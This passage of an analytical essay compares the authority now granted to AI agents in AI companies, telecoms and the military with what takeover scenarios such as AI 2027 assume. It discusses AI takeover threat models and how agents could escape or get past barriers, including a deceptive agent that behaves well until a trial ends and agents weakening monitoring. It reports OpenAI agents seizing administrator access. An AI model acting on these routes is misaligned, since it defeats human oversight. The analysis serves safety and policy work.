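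US policy sets a higher standard of human involvement for nuclear weapons. In a defense law of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use them. A month earlier, the American and Chinese presidents had affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. These statements still allow AI to analyse warnings of an attack. A president with only minutes to respond would rely partly on that analysis, so the difference between recommending and deciding matters here too.

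The 2023 directive could permit some of the targeting that governments hand to Agent-4 in the competing-AIs scenario, depending on the weapon and the review. Giving an AI nuclear command would contradict the 2024 policy.

### How near the two places are

The table compares both settings with the positions of U3 and Agent-4 before they seize anything. The scores for real systems are rough because little about their permissions is public.

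| System | Reach | Depth | Persistence | Hold over oversight | Sector span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3 in late 2025 and Agent-4 in September 2027 | High | Middle | Middle | Middle | Low |
| AI developers' internal agents | Middle to high | At least middle; power to grant rights not public | Middle, on evidence from early 2026 | Low to middle | Low |
| Claude in Maven, if a person approves each strike | High, mostly to read | Low | Not public | Not public | Low |

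Developers' internal agents are already near the scenarios' starting conditions on depth, persistence and sector span. They are probably close on reach too, at least those that write code for widely used systems. Hold over oversight is the most uncertain. Agents write and review code, some of which may belong to the monitoring, but the public evidence doesn't show them running security for a whole company. They also can't yet build their successors without people. U3 and Agent-4 both rely on that ability, though the five dimensions don't measure it.

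The Pentagon's systems resemble the scenarios much less at the start. Maven's reach and stakes are high, but its depth stays low as long as a person really decides. To match Agent-4's later military role, a government would have to let AI select and attack targets across many weapons without approval. For a new weapon, that would normally require a formal review by named officials, whereas an AI developer can extend an agent's permissions with an ordinary account change.

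## When, if ever, would projected and assumed authority meet?

AI developers can widen their agents' permissions at any time, while most telecom operators aim to reach Level 4 by 2030. Both have more to gain from granting authority as agents improve. They could keep granting more until agents have as much as takeover scenarios assume, or people could keep agents' authority well below that. An AI system might also become able to take authority that nobody had granted it.

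### The argument that restrictions will fail

Stix and colleagues compare their "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has or could get the means to cause loss of control, to a bomb that needs only a spark. They expect society to reach it for three reasons:

1. AI systems will keep getting more capable, including in ways that would help them escape control.
2. The more capable they are, the more companies and governments will gain by giving them wider permissions and more sensitive jobs.
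3. Restrictions will therefore come to cost more than people are willing to pay, or an AI system will find a way around them.

The first premise has the best support. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports on METR's tests of public models. According to its full title, these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", which is a problem for anyone who bases an agent's permissions on its test results.

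Ordinary accounting supports the second. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 faults a year, each human approval costs $20, and each mistake that the approver would have caught costs $5,000. Approval pays for itself as long as the rate of such mistakes stays above

$20 ÷ $5,000 = 0.4%

At an error rate of 1%, dropping the approval would save the company $2 million a year but cost it $5 million. If a better model lowers the rate to 0.1%, the cost falls to $500,000, and it makes sense to drop the approval. But the company can measure the rate only for the kinds of mistakes it has already seen.

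The third premise is the weakest. Stix and colleagues assume that restrictions will become undesirable or too difficult to keep, but people keep some costly safety rules for a long time. Airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit, although automation handles much of the flight. Stix and colleagues themselves want to rule out a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

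They describe two routes to vulnerability. In the human-led route, people misjudge an AI system, accept more risk for more usefulness, or give in to competitive pressure. The committee in *AI 2027* does all three. In the AI-led route, the system exploits a flaw to get resources nobody meant it to have, then uses them to gain more permissions, as U3 does in Clymer's story.

After that, the trigger could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a pure malfunction, in which a system with no bad aims fails. Their example is a rare string of characters that early GPT models couldn't recognise. When someone asked what it meant, a model explained the word "distribute". Stix and colleagues call every deployment in a vulnerable society "a roll of the dice" because nobody can rule out such faults in advance.

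Whether the dice must eventually come up badly depends on how the odds change. If the chance of a disastrous malfunction is 5% every year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

If safety work halves the annual risk every year, the total risk never exceeds about 10%, however long people wait. Stix and colleagues would probably answer that the risk won't fall so smoothly, since each new model, job or permission changes it.

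### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably rise indefinitely. But they think people can keep even very capable systems from acquiring dangerous power, and they expect AI to spread through the economy over decades.

"AI as Normal Technology" has its strongest evidence in areas where mistakes can do serious harm. It draws on a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most still relied on statistical methods that are decades old. One newer tool, which the health software company Epic sold to detect sepsis, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test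 results partly depended on diagnoses doctors had already made. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from crashes.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test an AI system in less important jobs before trusting it with more important ones. They think badly controlled AI will usually be a bad product, so companies will have commercial reasons to keep it under control, and regulators will step in where those reasons aren't enough.

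Narayanan and Kapoor's view allows for agents with substantial operational authority. They reject human approval of every action, because either the approver stops reviewing actions properly or the company loses business to a less careful rival. They prefer least privilege, audits, monitoring, reversible actions and automatic circuit breakers, which resemble the conditions NGMN wants for Level 4. On the five dimensions, agents in their future could have high reach and moderate depth, as long as persistence and hold over oversight stay low.

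Only about a fifth of respondents in the telecom surveys put their company at Level 3 or above overall, which is consistent with this account. Corporate IT fits less well, since most managers in the survey Zorz reported had recently let AI take over decisions from people.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, argues that organisations can limit agents much as they have long limited employees. A bank can require two people to open the vault, and stop whoever approves an invoice from also paying it. Such rules work even when nobody knows what an employee wants, which makes them especially useful for AI systems whose aims nobody can reliably inspect.

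But a second signature is a weaker safeguard when both come from copies of one model. Employees, unlike agents, also work at human speed and can go to prison. And a few employees already have enormous authority, such as administrators who can change any of a company's 20,000 servers. If the company limits agents only as strictly as staff, an agent that takes over an administrator's job will get administrative control of the whole fleet. Lee's comparison is a good guide to restricting most agents, but it doesn't cap the authority an agent could be given.

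### Why the brakes might not hold

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. While hospitals struggled with sepsis software, one study found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions to decide. This is good evidence of fast adoption, but it is weak evidence about operational authority because ChatGPT can influence a doctor but cannot order a drug. It gains only what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

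Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), argues that slow adoption is a fact about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. This is a fair argument about what AI can do, but a much weaker one about granted authority, because institutions grant that authority. Even a very capable model can get into a power company's control room only if the company lets it in or it breaks in.

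The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption is that it is weakest for AI companies and armed forces, the two settings that takeover scenarios use most. AI Futures Project expects the most important adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated, good at using AI, and free to put a new model to work on their own machines at once. They can learn from its mistakes without putting patients or passengers at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

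The two camps agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems. Their joint Asterisk article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, lists data centres, technology companies, nuclear weapons and government decisions among its examples. AI developers, whose agents already do much of the coding and research, are closer to giving AI such control than any telephone company is.

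Competition makes it harder to keep. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that unsafe companies have often lost. Cruise fell behind Waymo in self-driving cars after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They contrast this with social media, where competition did much less for safety and it is hard to prove which product caused which harm. An agent quietly weakening an AI company's internal monitoring would be more like the social media case, since outsiders might never find out.

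Trials in less important jobs can also give false comfort. Suppose an agent makes a disastrous mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, and an operator watches 500 tasks before trusting it. The chance of seeing no disaster is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

An agent that caused a disaster once in ten tasks would almost certainly fail the trial. An agent that caused one in every 1,000 tasks would probably pass and be deployed on 100,000 tasks a year, where it would cause about 100 disasters annually. The operator would have to watch about 3,000 of its tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. A hostile agent that could tell when the trial had ended could behave well until then, so no trial would expose it, however long it ran.

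### What the forecasts date

Operators' targets for 2030 are about how much authority software should have, because Level 4 describes decisions that software makes without a person. Most forecasts about advanced AI are instead about what it will be able to do, so putting both on one calendar makes them seem to predict the same event.

*AI 2027* gives dates for both, but as part of a story. Its calendar was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team started writing, according to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The authors have since moved their forecasts in both directions. When the scenario came out in April 2025, their medians for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for both Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. By the Asterisk statement later that year, they were 2030 for Kokotajlo,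 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen.

The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) forecast when there would be an "automated coder", AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than expected. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up engineers, and moved their dates slightly earlier.

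The largest revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, started from METR's assessment of Anthropic. If progress there has doubled in pace, and would be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, AI is multiplying it by

2.0 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7

which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows things down. METR's range is wide, however, and its two ends would give about 1.2 and 2.1.

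Others are less sure, some only slightly. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would speed up its own development enough to bring extreme superintelligence within three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil doubts that better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips and data, can sustain this for long. His median estimate for full automation is 2040.

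| Source | What would happen | When | What the date concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom operators surveyed by TM Forum | Level 4 or above, perhaps in only a few scenarios | By 2030, for most of them | Authority |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028, Kokotajlo's median | Capability |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Capability |
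| Patel, November 2026 | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Capability |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | 2040, median | Capability |

None of these sources gives a date for the handover of fleet-wide administrative control. The closest milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, because Lifland and colleagues define it by a choice a company would make. It is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. A company that acted on that preference would have hardly anyone left who could judge the AI's work. Its board could still overrule the AI, but would rarely know when it should. But a company could have that preference and still keep its researchers as supervisors and refuse to let any model grant rights.

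If Kokotajlo is right, superhuman AI researchers will exist before most operators reach Level 4, and projected and assumed authority will almost certainly first meet inside an AI company. If Erdil is right, operators may have all of the 2030s to widen their grants of authority one at a time, and the two could meet in ordinary businesses without anyone noticing when.

Doubts about superintelligence don't necessarily imply narrow grants of authority either. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) thinks models will soon be superhuman engineers of large computing clusters but will not become dramatically different in nature. Engineers who run clusters tend to have administrator rights over thousands of machines. An AI system could therefore be unremarkable at politics or strategy and still be the obvious candidate to control all of those machines.

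### When AI doesn't need to be given access

A takeover may not require operators to grant the authority that scenarios assume. An AI system that can break into an identity system doesn't need permission to run it, so the danger could grow even if operators kept every grant narrow.

Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large international group of experts, judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control in this way, though they were improving in relevant areas. In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator access at two companies but did not keep it, which fits METR's finding that agents could probably start a rogue deployment but not defend one. Gaining access now looks much easier for AI than keeping it.

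Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks this could change quickly. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimates a one in three chance, if nothing slows development, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre, without experience of the outside world, could be so capable that people would have very little chance of controlling it.

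A simple model shows when narrow grants stop helping. Suppose an AI system must get past three barriers to reach a company's identity system, and a wider grant would remove two of them.

| Chance of getting past each barrier | Success with a narrow grant (three barriers) | Success with a wide grant (one barrier) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 10% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 73% | 90% |

The narrow grant makes success a hundred times less likely for the weakest of these intruders, but only about a fifth less likely for the strongest. The model assumes that the barriers are independent and that the system tries once. Repeated attempts would raise the AI's chance of success, and an alarm on any barrier would lower it.

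AI Futures Project draws much the same conclusion about control in general. It considers monitoring and restriction valuable while AI is close to human level, partly because they buy time to find something better, but doesn't expect them to contain a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to moving down the table so readily. They argue that defenders have AI too and can examine their own systems before an attacker does, and that each flaw they repair lowers the attacker's chance of getting past a barrier. Their argument depends on defenders using comparably strong models and installing the repairs. In July, OpenAI had strong models and its own machines to protect, and its agents still found flaws that it had missed.

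An AI system could also get past the barriers by persuading people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at getting people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI system might not need that skill, because an engineer who grants an agent more access usually thinks doing so is in the company's interest and may have good figures to support this.

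### Proposals to slow or limit the grants

Legislators have been slow to act on any of this. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's giant talking tree, who takes a day to say hello.

Dario Amodei proposed a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

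The waiting period is unusual because it would limit what a developer may do with a model on its own machines, where the scenarios begin. At Anthropic's current pace, a 90-day wait would hold back about as much progress as a 180-day wait would have before the acceleration. This would give useful time for testing, but it would delay the grant of authority without limiting how much is granted. The terms of a rule about building successors also wouldn't stop a developer from putting the new model in charge of security. The resident evaluators might do more good if they could see which accounts the agents use.

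Christiano wants AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. This would make the competing-AIs scenario harder to start, since Agent-4 escapes by letting thieves steal it.

Plan A, which AI Futures Project published in July 2026, goes much further. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a wish list, not a prediction. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of AI chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that each country could inspect. From the early 2030s they would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, then hold it for about ten years at the level of the most gifted humans. AI systems would spend that time on alignment research, among other things, while AI from other companies and countries monitored them.

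The plan projects that inspectors would find 98.5% of chips. For every million chips, 15,000 would stay hidden, more than the 10,000 H100 equivalents that U3's copies buy in Clymer's story. By the plan's calculations, a secret project would still need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

Plan A also limits the data centres' connections to the outside world so tightly that copying out a model's weights would take decades. If the weights fill two terabytes and copying them must take 20 years, the connection can carry only about 3 kilobytes a second, or some 500 words. That might be enough for a research institute, but not for AI that performs most office jobs, which Plan A also describes. Copies working for customers would presumably need faster connections and some other protection.

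Plan A proposes that around 2040, once people are very certain that AI systems are aligned, governments give them what it calls the sovereignty layer. Politicians would still make everyday policy, but an AI system would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. This is very high authority, and nobody can yet meet the conditions for granting it. It would have to score high on persistence to work, because a coup leader who could revoke the AI's control of the missiles would do so first. Plan A therefore ends by deliberately granting a kind of authority that the scenarios treat as a disaster, and whether this goes well depends on the decade of research before it.

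### Signs that the two are converging

The signs of convergence would differ by dimension. Outsiders could see some in product documentation, such as a cloud company letting agents hold roles it now denies them. Only an evaluator inside the company or an incident would reveal others. The clearest sign for persistence has already appeared once, when OpenAI's models created administrator accounts.

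| Dimension | What would have to change | An observable sign | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Agents move from one service or network task to all of an organisation's machines | Operators claim Level 4 for whole networks, or put agents in charge of device management | Separate accounts for each service, and staged changes |
| Depth | Agents gain the power to grant rights, to themselves or to agents they create | Microsoft lets registered agents hold its Global Administrator role, or a Level 5 system issues its own permissions | Human approval of every new right, enforced by a system that agents can't alter |
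| Persistence | Access survives removal, or owners can no longer bear to remove it | Responders find accounts that no person created, or operators stop rehearsing work without the agent | Expiring credentials, practised shutdowns, and enough skilled staff to keep essential services running |
| Hold over oversight | Agents run the security and monitoring that are supposed to check them | A developer puts its strongest model in charge of security, or relies on copies of it as monitors | Logs and monitors beyond the agents' reach, and outside evaluators with access to account records |
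| Sector span | One supplier's agent can change machines at many organisations, or agents at different operators coordinate | A supplier's agent releases updates without human review, or investigators find agents at separate companies exchanging messages | Customers' control over when to accept updates, varied equipment, and manual controls on site |
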